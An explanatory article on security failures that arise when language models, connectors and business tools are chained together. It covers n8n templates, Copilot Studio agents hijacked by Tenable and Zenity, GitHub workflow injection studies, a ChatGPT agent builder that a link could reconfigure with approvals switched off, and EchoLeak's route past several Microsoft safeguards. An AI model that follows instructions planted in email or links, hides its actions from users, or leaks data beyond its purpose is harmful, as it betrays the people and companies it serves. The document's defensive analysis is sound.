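# Safety risks that arise only when several AI models and business tools are chained together

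## How business automations chain models and tools

A business automation is software that carries out a routine office task, such as answering an enquiry or filing an invoice, without a person starting each step. Many companies now use language models in their automations and link them to mail, customer records and other business software. The chain may also include image and speech models. The whole chain is a composed system, which consists of its components (models, filters, applications and the links between them) and how they are connected, including their permissions, settings and data flows. Even if every component passes its own tests, the composed system can leak a customer's data or send a message that nobody at the company wanted to send. Evidence of such failures comes from security researchers' demonstrations, laboratory experiments and at least one large breach.

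### The parts of an automation

People who do not program build much of this software. On a no-code platform they fill in forms, draw a diagram or describe the task in plain English, and the platform turns that into a running automation. One such platform is the open-source n8n, where users draw automations as boxes joined by lines. Its *Key concept glossary* calls each box a node and the whole diagram a workflow. Users can also import templates, which are ready-made workflows published by n8n or other users, and fill in their own account details.

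A workflow begins with a trigger, a node that starts a run when something happens, such as an email arriving or a customer submitting a form. The nodes after it perform what n8n's *Node types* lists as actions. A model step sends text to a language model and gets text back. A logic step filters, reformats or branches, for instance by sending messages about invoices down one path and everything else down another. A connector is a ready-made link that lets the automation read or change data in another application. The last connector in the chain often performs the outgoing action, which sends a message outside the company or changes a record.

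A model step can be either a fixed chain or an agent. In a fixed chain, which n8n calls an AI chain, the designer sets the sequence of steps in advance. An agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through connectors or other tools, so text that reaches it can affect which connectors run. In a fixed chain, text can affect only the content that the connectors carry, though this is often enough to do damage.

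In n8n, users write expressions to fill a field in one node with data from an earlier node. An expression can insert the first model's output into the second model's prompt. The second model receives this output as ordinary text, with nothing to show who originally wrote it unless the user adds a label.

Connectors also need permission to act. In the usual procedure, described in a reply to Suheb's forum question *How do I connect n8n workflows with external APIs*, the workflow's author clicks a button, logs in to the other service and grants permissions. This creates access tokens, which are digital keys that let the workflow act in that service on a user's or company's behalf. n8n encrypts the credentials it stores and lets only certain types of node read them. KNIME, another low-code platform, can give a workflow short-lived tokens with limited scope and keep the refresh token that generates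 them in its own store, according to KNIME's *Community Hub Secrets Guide*. Encryption and short lifetimes make a token harder to steal, but they don't stop a workflow from using a valid token to send a message by mistake.

### A support email and two models

Suppose a company automates its support desk. When an email arrives, Model A summarises it in a few lines. Model B reads the summary, looks up the customer's record through a connector and drafts a reply. A mail connector then sends the reply to the email's sender without any employee seeing it first.

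*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a public n8n template similar to the support desk in the example. It checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, has a model sort the messages into categories, and generates a reply suited to each category. The template saves each reply as a draft for a person to decide whether to send, while the support desk sends its replies without that review.

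Testers would check each component for something different. Model A's summaries should include everything the customer asked for and add nothing the customer did not write. The lookup connector should return the record that matches the query and refuse any query without a valid token. Model B should use the record it is given to answer the request in the summary accurately and in the company's tone. The mail connector should deliver the right text, once, to the address it receives.

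All of them could score perfectly, and the chain could still leak a customer's data. For example, a stranger emails to ask for details from another customer's record. Model A summarises the email faithfully, so the summary includes the request. Model B's job is to answer requests, so it asks the lookup connector for the record. The connector returns it, because its token covers the whole customer database. The automation's author gave it that access because they could not know in advance which customers would write. The mail connector then sends the reply to the stranger.

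The chain broke the rule that information about a customer goes only to that customer. No single component is responsible for enforcing this rule. Model A never handles the records, the lookup connector has no information about who will receive the result, and the mail connector has none about whose data the message contains. n8n offers a test of the whole workflow, called an evaluation, in which the user runs a set of test cases and compares the results with the expected output. An evaluation would catch this leak if the test cases included such an email.

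### Why a model can take data for instructions

The leak depends on model B acting on text that an outsider wrote. Older technologies had the same problem and largely solved it by separating commands from data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so whistling into the receiver could trigger commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how Signaling System 7, a standard of the 1980s, stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness in SQL injection, where text that a visitor typed into a web form became part of a command in SQL, the language of database queries. Parameterised queries fixed this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so that the database can never run the text as a command.

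Language models have no separate channel for instructions. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only ever predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. That text includes both the company's instructions and the stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how a model represents its input. A conventional model converts a given token into the same list of numbers wherever it appears, so the model has to work out from context whether the token belongs to a command or to a document.

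Language models separate instructions from data imperfectly. Zverev and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of instructions and data and inserting an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model that separates the two well follows the extra instruction when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. None of the models in their earlier study did this reliably. The ASIDE method changes the model itself by applying a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent data tokens, so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard versions of the same models. Planted instructions also succeeded less often, though the problem is far from solved. Their average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

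ASIDE also needs something outside the model to label each token as instruction or data. The label is obvious for an incoming email but less obvious for the summary that model A wrote from it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives a reason to think that no fixed label will work. In its example, an outsider's email asks when a company's next model will come out. The email is data if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but if the user wants the inbox answered, it carries an implied instruction to reply with the date, which conflicts with a standing rule against sharing project details outside the company. Similarly, model A can summarize an email well while treating all of it as data, but model B must treat some of what customers write as requests in order to answer them.

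Developers try to manage this with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that models are trained to follow when instructions conflict. In Kariyappa and Suh's version, the application operator's system prompt comes first, followed by the user, the conversation history and tool outputs. They distinguish several ways a model can break the ranking. It may overlook the relevant instruction, find it but resolve the conflict wrongly, or reason correctly and then write a reply that ignores the reasoning. In one test, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code and then revealed it.

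Chaining adds a problem that better training of model B would not fix. Suppose the support workflow pastes model A's summary into the user's part of model B's prompt. This moves the stranger's words from the lowest rank to the second highest, so even a model that applied the ranking perfectly would follow any instructions in them unless the system prompt forbade it.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no account on the system and never types into it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built around GPT-4.

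David C recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate powers. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in this view a language model is "inherently confusable", and prompt injection may never be fully fixable the way SQL injection is. The article passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, model B could open only the record of the person who wrote the email.

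Measured attack success rates vary with the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. To win, a contestant generally had to make the model take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply to the user. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not a real-world frequency. The average was higher on the benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026), where a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised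 and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Newer or more capable models did not do consistently better. By the judge's count, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

The two sets of percentages come from different tasks with different criteria, so they do not show that the problem grew between March and October. The low end of the range matters most for the support desk, because anyone can email a support address any number of times. A success rate of half a percent per attempt gives little protection against someone who keeps trying.

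### The test for a composition failure

Safety engineers saw this pattern long before language models. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that traditional safety tools assume accidents begin with a component failure, but that a growing share of losses involve components "all independently working as designed". Software is a prime example, since it does not wear out. In these losses, it does what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. Leveson's chapter in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, describes unsafe interactions among components "none of which may have failed". The *STPA Primer* calls the results component interaction accidents, to distinguish them from component failure accidents.

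One test for a composition failure in a chain of models and tools is whether the connected whole did harm even though each component met its own specification. The support desk example meets this test, and so, broadly, does an aviation case in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem new to the 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 differed from the tanker in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. The subsystem's good performance in the tanker was weak evidence of how it would perform in the MAX-8. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that even full knowledge that a component operates correctly is not enough to support a claim about the safety of the whole.

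An ordinary bug can produce the same harm. If the lookup connector confused customers who share a surname, it could return the wrong record, and a customer would again receive somebody else's data. But testing the connector alone would expose that bug, and repairing the connector would fix it. The problem with the stranger's email can't be fixed by changing either model alone. Model A's summaries would be useless if they left out requests, and model B couldn't answer anyone if it ignored requests. The fix has to go into the connection between the parts, for example by limiting each lookup to the record of the person who sent the email.

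The test should use the specifications that existed before the incident. Otherwise, somebody can always say afterward that model B should not have disclosed another customer's details, and classify the case as an ordinary bug. Model B did fall short if the vendor had promised that it would resist planted instructions, but not if the company had asked only for accurate and polite replies.

Many real cases mix the two. Leveson observes that several kinds of cause usually contribute to a loss together, which can easily happen in an automation. In the opinion piece *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, Adithyan RK (2026) points out that developers often give connectors far broader permissions than the task needs because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. A tester could find this flaw by examining the connector alone, but it may do no harm for years, until somebody connects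 a model that reads strangers' mail. RK also describes a chain much like the support desk, in which a model summarises an untrusted document and hands the summary to an agent that can change a production system. This in effect gives an outsider influence over that system.

The choice of model matters too. In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most robust one, so RK goes too far in concluding that the model is "rarely the weak point". Still, no model on the list was safe enough to make the connections irrelevant.

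### What 6,003 public workflows contain

To find out how many automations are structured like the support desk, Tang and colleagues studied n8n's public template library. After removing duplicates, they had 6,003 workflows that contained at least one language-model component and some working logic. Each workflow is a file that lists the nodes, their settings and the connections between them. The researchers analysed the files without running them. From every model step, they followed the connections forward for up to six steps, looking for an external action, which is a node that may interact with an outside service or have side effects, such as sending an email. They then sorted the workflows by what lay along these paths.

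| What the analysis found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model output can reach an outside action through a logic step | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Model output can reach an outside action with no detected check | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Model output can reach an outside action through a detected human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path from a model step to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

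In the top two rows combined, 4,101 workflows (68.32%) have a path for model output to reach an outside action with no human approval that the analysis could detect. Another 2.78% have an approval step.

The researchers gave each workflow one label, even if it contained several paths. A workflow went in the human-approval row if at least one path included human approval, and otherwise in the logic row if at least one path went through a logic step. The 26.52% is therefore a minimum for the share of workflows with at least one unchecked path, since some of the 167 workflows with an approval step may also have a path that avoids it. The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and found that their program had traced the paths correctly.

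Other choices could skew the figures in the opposite direction. The program recognised human approval only from dedicated approval nodes or explicit phrases, so it may have missed informal arrangements. "Outside action" also covers storage and databases as well as email, and a workflow that writes a summary into the company's own spreadsheet is much less worrying than one that messages strangers.

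The largest row needs the most care, because a logic step may only reformat text or choose a branch, without checking security. If the support desk added a step that moved urgent emails to a faster queue, it would move from the 26.52% group to the 41.80% group and leak exactly as before. Even elaborate checks may test for something other than security. Tang and colleagues examine an invoice template that repairs the format of the model's output, searches for duplicates, compares the result with a database and asks a person about doubtful cases. These steps catch malformed or inconsistent entries, but they do not confirm that the amounts match the original invoice.

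Error handling helps little here either. The researchers found some form of it in 1,829 workflows but could tie it to a model's output in only 684. Most of it consists of settings that retry a failed step or continue past it. No step fails in a composition failure, so these settings are never triggered.

The sample is also limited because public templates are often tutorials or demonstrations, and a company that imports one may add or remove an approval step. Private workflows may have stronger or weaker safeguards than public ones. A template file can show that a path from a model to a mailbox exists, but not what text will travel along it or how the model will respond to a hostile email. Finding out how many of these workflows an outsider could hijack requires running them.

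## No-code agents in Copilot Studio, and how common such flaws are

In 2025 two security companies, Tenable and Zenity, each built and attacked an automation of this kind on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code platform for agents. A user of the platform writes instructions in plain English, chooses which connectors the agent may use and publishes it. Tenable's agent took travel bookings, and Zenity's copied a customer-service agent that Microsoft had presented as an example of what the platform could do.

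### A travel agent with access to every booking

The agent in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) handled bookings in conversation with customers, without an employee. Its records were stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing company files and lists. Tenable filled them with invented names and credit card details. The agent could use three SharePoint actions: "create item" to log a new reservation, "get item" to fetch one and send the customer a summary, and "update item" to change one, such as by moving its dates. A separate knowledge base listed the prices of extras such as a spa day.

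Tenable instructed the agent in writing to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to the company's press release, reproduced in KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*. As a second precaution, the researchers chose the "get item" action over the similar "get items", expecting this to limit each customer to one reservation at a time.

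Neither precaution worked. When the researchers asked for several reservations at once, the agent ran "get item" once for each and returned all the bookings, including other customers' card details. They then got it to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to zero, which it could do because the permission to update a reservation covered the price as well as the dates.

The mistake about "get item" is easy to make. The action returns one record per call, but an agent can call it any number of times, and the connector did not check whether the reservation belonged to the person asking for it. Even Tenable's security researchers reported the action's reach as a discovery, so an office worker choosing from a menu of actions is unlikely to foresee it.

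The identity rule would not have prevented the price change even if the agent had followed it, because a genuine customer could have proved who they were and then asked for a free trip. The rule restricted who could change a booking, but Tenable had set no limit outside the model on which parts of the booking a customer could change.

This case only partly meets the test for a composition failure. The SharePoint actions met their specifications, since they fetched and changed the records they were told to. The model did not, because it gave out bookings without the identity check. But a model that followed its instructions more reliably would have fixed only part of the problem, because the price field would still have been open to any customer who passed the check.

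Press accounts disagree about whether this was Microsoft's flaw. Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* calls it a critical vulnerability in the platform. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes it to how the agent reads instructions and to its broad permissions, not to the platform's code. Petri's account fits the evidence better. Tenable's post mentions neither a response from Microsoft nor a fix, and all of its advice is for the companies that build agents. It recommends that they list every system an agent can reach, move sensitive data out of its reach and limit updates to the fields the job requires. Tenable adds that this last step may require splitting up the company's data stores. That is a lot to ask of someone who chose a no-code platform to avoid technical work, so the platform's design deserves some of the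 blame.

Tenable sells a product for finding such risks and advertises it in the post. It also designed the agent it attacked and reported no success rate. The demonstration is good evidence that an agent with these permissions can fail this way, but it can't show how many companies have built one like it.

### A customer-service agent that wrote to a stranger

Zenity started from a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft showed in a video released in October 2024. The agent watches an inbox for customer requests, looks up each customer's previous engagements, identifies the consultant who should handle the request and emails that person the details, all without an employee having to do anything.

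Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story*, describes the simplified replica that Zenity built. Every new email to one address triggered the replica. It could read a file that matched customer accounts to the staff responsible for them, fetch customer records from Salesforce (a widely used customer management system) and send email. Its written instructions detailed what it should do and how. Sharbat mentions no explicit ban on emailing outsiders, but the job only called for emails to colleagues.

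Zenity's researchers then wrote to the inbox as a stranger would. Their first emails got the agent to reply with the names of its data sources and tools. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in July 2025, later emails got it to send the whole file of account owners, and then dozens of customer records from Salesforce, as many as would fit in one email. Nobody clicked on anything or approved a message. This was indirect prompt injection, delivered by email, whereas Tenable's researchers had typed their requests to the agent directly.

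Data left the company because two assumptions failed. The first was that the model would treat an incoming email only as a request to pass on. The second was that an agent meant to write to colleagues would write only to them, and this would have been easy to enforce. Unlike the support desk described earlier, this agent never has to answer strangers, so a mail connector that sent only to company addresses would have stopped both leaks, whatever the model had read.

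Zenity advises specifying which addresses can trigger an agent. This suits an internal inbox better than a customer-service one, which exists to receive mail from people the company may not know yet.

Microsoft treated this as a flaw in its platform. Zenity reported it on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that it was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions and blocks them before they reach the agent. The emails from the demonstration no longer worked, but Zenity warns that other wordings could still get through.

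Zenity also sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to call the problem unsolved. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, a commentary for Microsoft software administrators, starts out suspicious that security companies exaggerate. But it takes Zenity's report seriously because Microsoft did, and it agrees that the fix covers only the attack as Zenity described it.

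Later events support that reading. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that another company, Capsule Security, had found prompt injection flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. The flaws let outsiders extract company data through public web forms. Microsoft and Salesforce have patched them.

Prompt injection also fits awkwardly into the older categories in the official catalogue of software flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, a record that Microsoft filed, describes a Copilot Studio flaw that let someone without an account view sensitive information. It classifies the flaw as command injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in its input. A programmer can list those elements for a database query but not for an email in plain English, so a filter has to classify the email by its meaning and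 will sometimes get it wrong.

### Why a written rule is not an access control

An access control is a check that software makes outside the model. When a logged-in customer tries to open a booking on a travel company's website, for example, the site refuses access unless the booking belongs to that account. Rewording the request doesn't change the result.

The model reads the rules in its prompt and the customer's message as part of the same input, so a rule makes a harmful action less likely but not impossible. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does not count such rules as safeguards, because an instruction to ignore injection attempts is still "part of the same natural-language context being attacked".

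The permissions decide how much harm follows when the rule fails. In both demonstrations they were much broader than the job.

| Action | What the job needed | What the permission allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "Get item" in the travel agent | The booking of the customer in the conversation | Any booking, any number of times, with card details |
| "Update item" in the travel agent | Changes to dates and similar details | Changes to the price as well |
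| Salesforce lookup in the customer-service agent | The record of the customer who wrote | Records of many other customers |
| Outgoing email in the customer-service agent | Messages to colleagues | Messages to any address |

If the permissions had matched the middle column, a misled model could still have made mistakes, such as moving a customer's travel dates or sending a request to the wrong colleague. But it could not have sent anyone else's data to a stranger, because the connector would have blocked it.

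Matching them is hard because, as with the support desk, the builder cannot know in advance which customers will get in touch. The platform has to identify the customer from a source the model cannot alter, such as a login, and apply that identity to every lookup. Otherwise, the builder's easiest choice is to give the agent access to everything and instruct it to be careful.

Microsoft has since added a check between the model and the connectors. Its security product Defender can inspect each action that a Copilot Studio agent is about to take and block it before it runs (Microsoft, 2026). This is more robust than an instruction in the prompt because it operates outside the agent. But Defender has to judge whether an action fits the agent's purpose, and fetching a booking looks the same whether or not the right customer asked for it. Microsoft acknowledges that a hijacked agent can stay within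 its permissions, which makes the misuse hard to detect.

### Who builds these agents, and who checks them

The people who set these permissions are often not programmers. Microsoft says in its Defender documentation that such platforms let non-technical users build and deploy agents "without centralized security review or controls in place". A support employee can connect an agent to customer records and publish it without anyone in the security department seeing it. Tenable says in a press release that the excess permissions are often not obvious to the person granting them.

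Microsoft also says it repeatedly sees customers share agents too widely, open them to people who have not logged in, or give them more privileges than they need. A list of ten common problems from Microsoft (2026) includes agents with no written instructions and agents with no active owner, for instance because the owner's account is disabled. An ownerless agent can keep its access to company data while nobody is responsible for updating it or switching it off.

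Microsoft sells both Copilot Studio and the security product it recommends for these problems. Still, it has little reason to exaggerate the faults of agents on its own platform, so its account of careless configuration is probably reliable. Microsoft has also accepted the main point about composition. It writes that an autonomous system can be "working as designed" while taking steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, for instance because its permissions were too broad.

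Office 365 for IT Pros suggests limiting who can build agents and reviewing each one before publication. A reviewer who checked what the travel agent's "update item" action could change would have found the price field in minutes. However, waiting for approval removes much of the speed that makes no-code platforms attractive.

### An agent that a link could build

A review before publication helps only if a person does the publishing. In July 2026 Zenity disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's builder for workspace agents, which a company's employees create by describing them in conversation. These agents can connect to services such as Outlook, Gmail, Slack and SharePoint, and run on a schedule. Zenity Labs explains that after describing an agent, the employee normally reviews the settings, connects the tools, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it.

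One click on a malicious link could replace all of those decisions. The link could contain an attacker's instructions, which the builder followed as soon as the page opened. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), this created a working agent with the employee's access to company applications and its approval prompts turned off. The attacker could keep sending it instructions long after the click.

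According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, the attack required the employee to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents and have already authorised at least one connector. Because the employee had authorised the connector earlier for their own use of ChatGPT, no new consent screen appeared when the new agent began to use it.

Zenity traces the flaw to two design choices. First, the builder acted on text from a link without asking the user to confirm it. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which an outside link or page makes a logged-in person's browser issue commands they never intended. Second, the builder let the same plain-English instructions change security settings, including the requirement for human approval. Actions such as sending email required approval by default to guard against malicious instructions, but those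 instructions could turn the requirement off. The preview also ran the new agent on real accounts, though a user might assume it was a harmless test.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and by 8 June OpenAI had closed this route by removing the feature that let a link carry instructions. Zenity does not mention any change to the builder's ability to switch off approvals on request, so another way of getting text into the builder could cause the same problem. Letting users change the approval setting only by clicking would avoid this, but it would make building by conversation less convenient.

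### Injection flaws in GitHub workflows

Individual demonstrations cannot show how many working automations have similar flaws. The largest public collection of automations is on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Its GitHub Actions service runs a workflow when something happens in a project, such as a member of the public filing an issue (a bug report or request). Programmers write most of these workflows, so they are poor evidence of how skilled Copilot Studio's users are. But they have the same structure, in which a stranger's text triggers a run, a model reads the text, and a later step acts with the project's permissions.

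Wang and colleagues began with 1,035 reusable building blocks for AI tasks, known as actions, and collected 13,392 workflows that used them, from 10,792 projects. They wrote a program, TaintAWI, that checks each workflow file for flaws without running it. The program marks any text that an outsider can write and traces where it goes. When marked text enters a model's prompt, the program also marks the model's output, because the text may have influenced it. It raises an alert if marked text reaches an agent with tools or a later script that can change something. Finally, it drops cases where a guard keeps outsiders away, such as a list of permitted users or a maintainer's approval.

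One of the vulnerable workflows belonged to OpenAI's project for Codex, its coding agent. A model read each new issue and chose labels for it, and a script then applied them. The workflow had both kinds of path, because the outsider's text reached an agent that could act on it directly, and the agent's answer controlled the script.

TaintAWI found 881 workflows where an outsider's text could travel along such a path. Guards protected 362, which left 519 alerts. The researchers reviewed every alert by hand and judged 496 (95.6%) to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms. The confirmed cases make up 3.7% of the sample. Other people had already publicly reported 153 of these cases, but the maintainers had not fixed them.

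Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody knows the true total. Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same workflows, checked 400 of the alerts that TaintAWI had not raised, and found 13 real flaws. The four scanners raised roughly 5,700 such alerts in total, with some overlap, so a rough extrapolation gives fewer than 200 missed flaws and a true share of about 5%. Flaws that all five scanners missed would add to that.

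The best of the other scanners found only 78 of the 496 confirmed flaws. These scanners could follow a stranger's text into a prompt but no further, and 419 of the flaws depended on the model's output reaching an ordinary script. Without its rule for marking model outputs, TaintAWI itself found only 103. A check that examines only the prompt therefore misses most of these flaws, because the dangerous step comes later and looks harmless by itself.

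The flaws were also very unevenly spread. For each of five popular actions, the table shows the number of confirmed cases divided by the number of workflows using the action, and whether the action has a built-in setting for who may start it.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed flaws | Share | Built-in control on who may start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |
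| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two actions with a built-in control have by far the lowest rates. This isn't a controlled comparison, because people use the actions for different jobs. Copying may also affect the rates, since seven of the 26 workflows whose maintainers replied to the researchers have the same file name, which suggests a shared template. Even so, of the 881 workflows with a risky path, 335 had protection from a control built into the action, and only 56 had an effective check that the author had added. Most workflow authors did not add a safeguard themselves, so the default setting mattered a great deal. The same is probably true of people who build agents by filling in forms.

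The overall figure of 3.7% is a poor measure of severity. The most common effect, possible in 391 cases, was a change on GitHub itself, which could be as minor as adding a label or comment. In 307 cases an outsider could influence commands or tools that the workflow ran, which is potentially much worse. The researchers judged exploitability by reading the files, and they acknowledge that a project's own policies, missing credentials or failed runs could block some attacks in practice. They gave priority to reporting 187 previously unknown flaws, but 102 of the projects concerned had no private channel for security reports. Maintainers sent 26 replies and accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws.

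*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also covered n8n's public templates, and found that outsiders could hijack eight of 9,154, along with 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows. Tang and colleagues found an unapproved path from a model to an outside action in far more n8n templates, so the number of templates with such a path is a poor guide to how many an outsider can hijack. Eight is best read as a minimum, though, because a failed attempt does not prove that a template is safe, and a template may become more dangerous once a company connects it to real customer records.

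Neither study covers Copilot Studio, where companies keep their agents private. Microsoft is better placed to measure the problem there, because Defender can detect every custom agent a customer has created on the platform.

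## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

Tenable and Zenity attacked agents they had built themselves, but EchoLeak was a flaw in a finished product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office applications. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email, and Copilot would later pass the company's private data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

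Copilot answers a question by searching the company's material for relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) lists the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats among the places it searches. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can put text where the search may find it by emailing an employee.

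### Discovery, repair and disclosure

Ravia's team, Aim Labs, then part of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Aim published its research and Microsoft published an advisory on the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

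No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft reported no exploitation in its advisory, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none three days later. The stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, so the company was in a good position to check.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but Copilot users ask such questions in the course of their work. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. In those, the data leaked when the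 user clicked a link, whereas Aim's attack needed no click and got past several safeguards in a row.

### Why the flaw has two severity scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists both scores and the ratings behind them. In both assessments, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet with little difficulty, without an account or any action by the victim, and the loss of confidentiality was high.

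Microsoft and the database disagree on two ratings. Microsoft saw a small effect on integrity, meaning an attacker's ability to alter data, and the database saw none. Microsoft also rated the scope as changed, while the database rated it as unchanged. According to CERT/CC's *Scope*, scope changes when a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's own privileges. Under the standard formula, changing the scope rating alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the small effect on integrity accounts for the rest of the difference.

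The record gives no reason for the database's choice. NIST, which runs the database, explained an "unchanged" rating for another flaw in a 2023 comparison of scores, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Nozomi Networks Inc*. The agency said that nobody had identified a security boundary being crossed. EchoLeak, like any confused deputy attack, is hard to rate on this point. An outsider's text reached internal files, which looks like crossing a boundary, but Copilot already had permission to read those files, so formally it never exceeded its privileges.

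### The safeguards between the email and the attacker

Microsoft had several defenses against such an attack, and Ravia describes how Aim got past each one. Reddy and Gujral's analysis relies on Ravia's account, so it isn't independent confirmation, though Microsoft accepted Aim's report and fixed the flaw.

The email first had to pass a classifier trained to catch planted instructions before they reached Copilot's model. Aim worded the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, and the classifier let them through. This safeguard works only if the model ignores requests addressed to someone else, and Copilot's model did not. A stricter classifier would risk blocking legitimate email, since clients and suppliers routinely send employees requests. Ravia adds that training a better one would take a large and varied collection of real attacks, which hardly exists.

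Another safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Such links can leak data because whoever runs a website can read the full address that a browser requests, including any private text the model has put in it. Microsoft's filter missed some link formats that the chat window accepted, so Aim could leak data if the user clicked a link. The filter had the same gap for pictures, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays the answer, so the attack no longer needed a click.

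The browser still blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, because Microsoft had given Copilot's web page a list of sites from which it could load pictures and that server was not on it. Such a list fails to keep data in if a permitted site passes requests on to other sites. Aim found two permitted Microsoft services that would fetch material from other addresses on request. The one in SharePoint required the employee to accept an invitation from the attacker, but the one in Teams required no such step. The browser contacted Microsoft's service, as the list allowed, and the service then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

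Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, which could have alerted the employee to a strange email. Aim's email got the model to omit that citation. Citations were a poor safeguard against a hijacked model because the model controlled whether they appeared.

### Outside mail and internal files in one prompt

EchoLeak required Copilot to read both internal files and outside email, and to have a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An outsider would have had no easy way to give Copilot instructions if it had read only internal files, and could have stolen much less if it had read only outside email, although emails from clients can be confidential too.

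When an employee asked Copilot a question, the outsider's email and internal files could end up in the same prompt. For example, if someone asks about the company's leave rules, Copilot's search may return both an internal policy document and the outsider's email because both appear relevant. The search runs with the employee's access rights, so the outsider's instructions could apply to anything in the prompt, including earlier chat messages and files Copilot had fetched for the employee.

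Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. An email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use data from inside it. A similar rule of thumb is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

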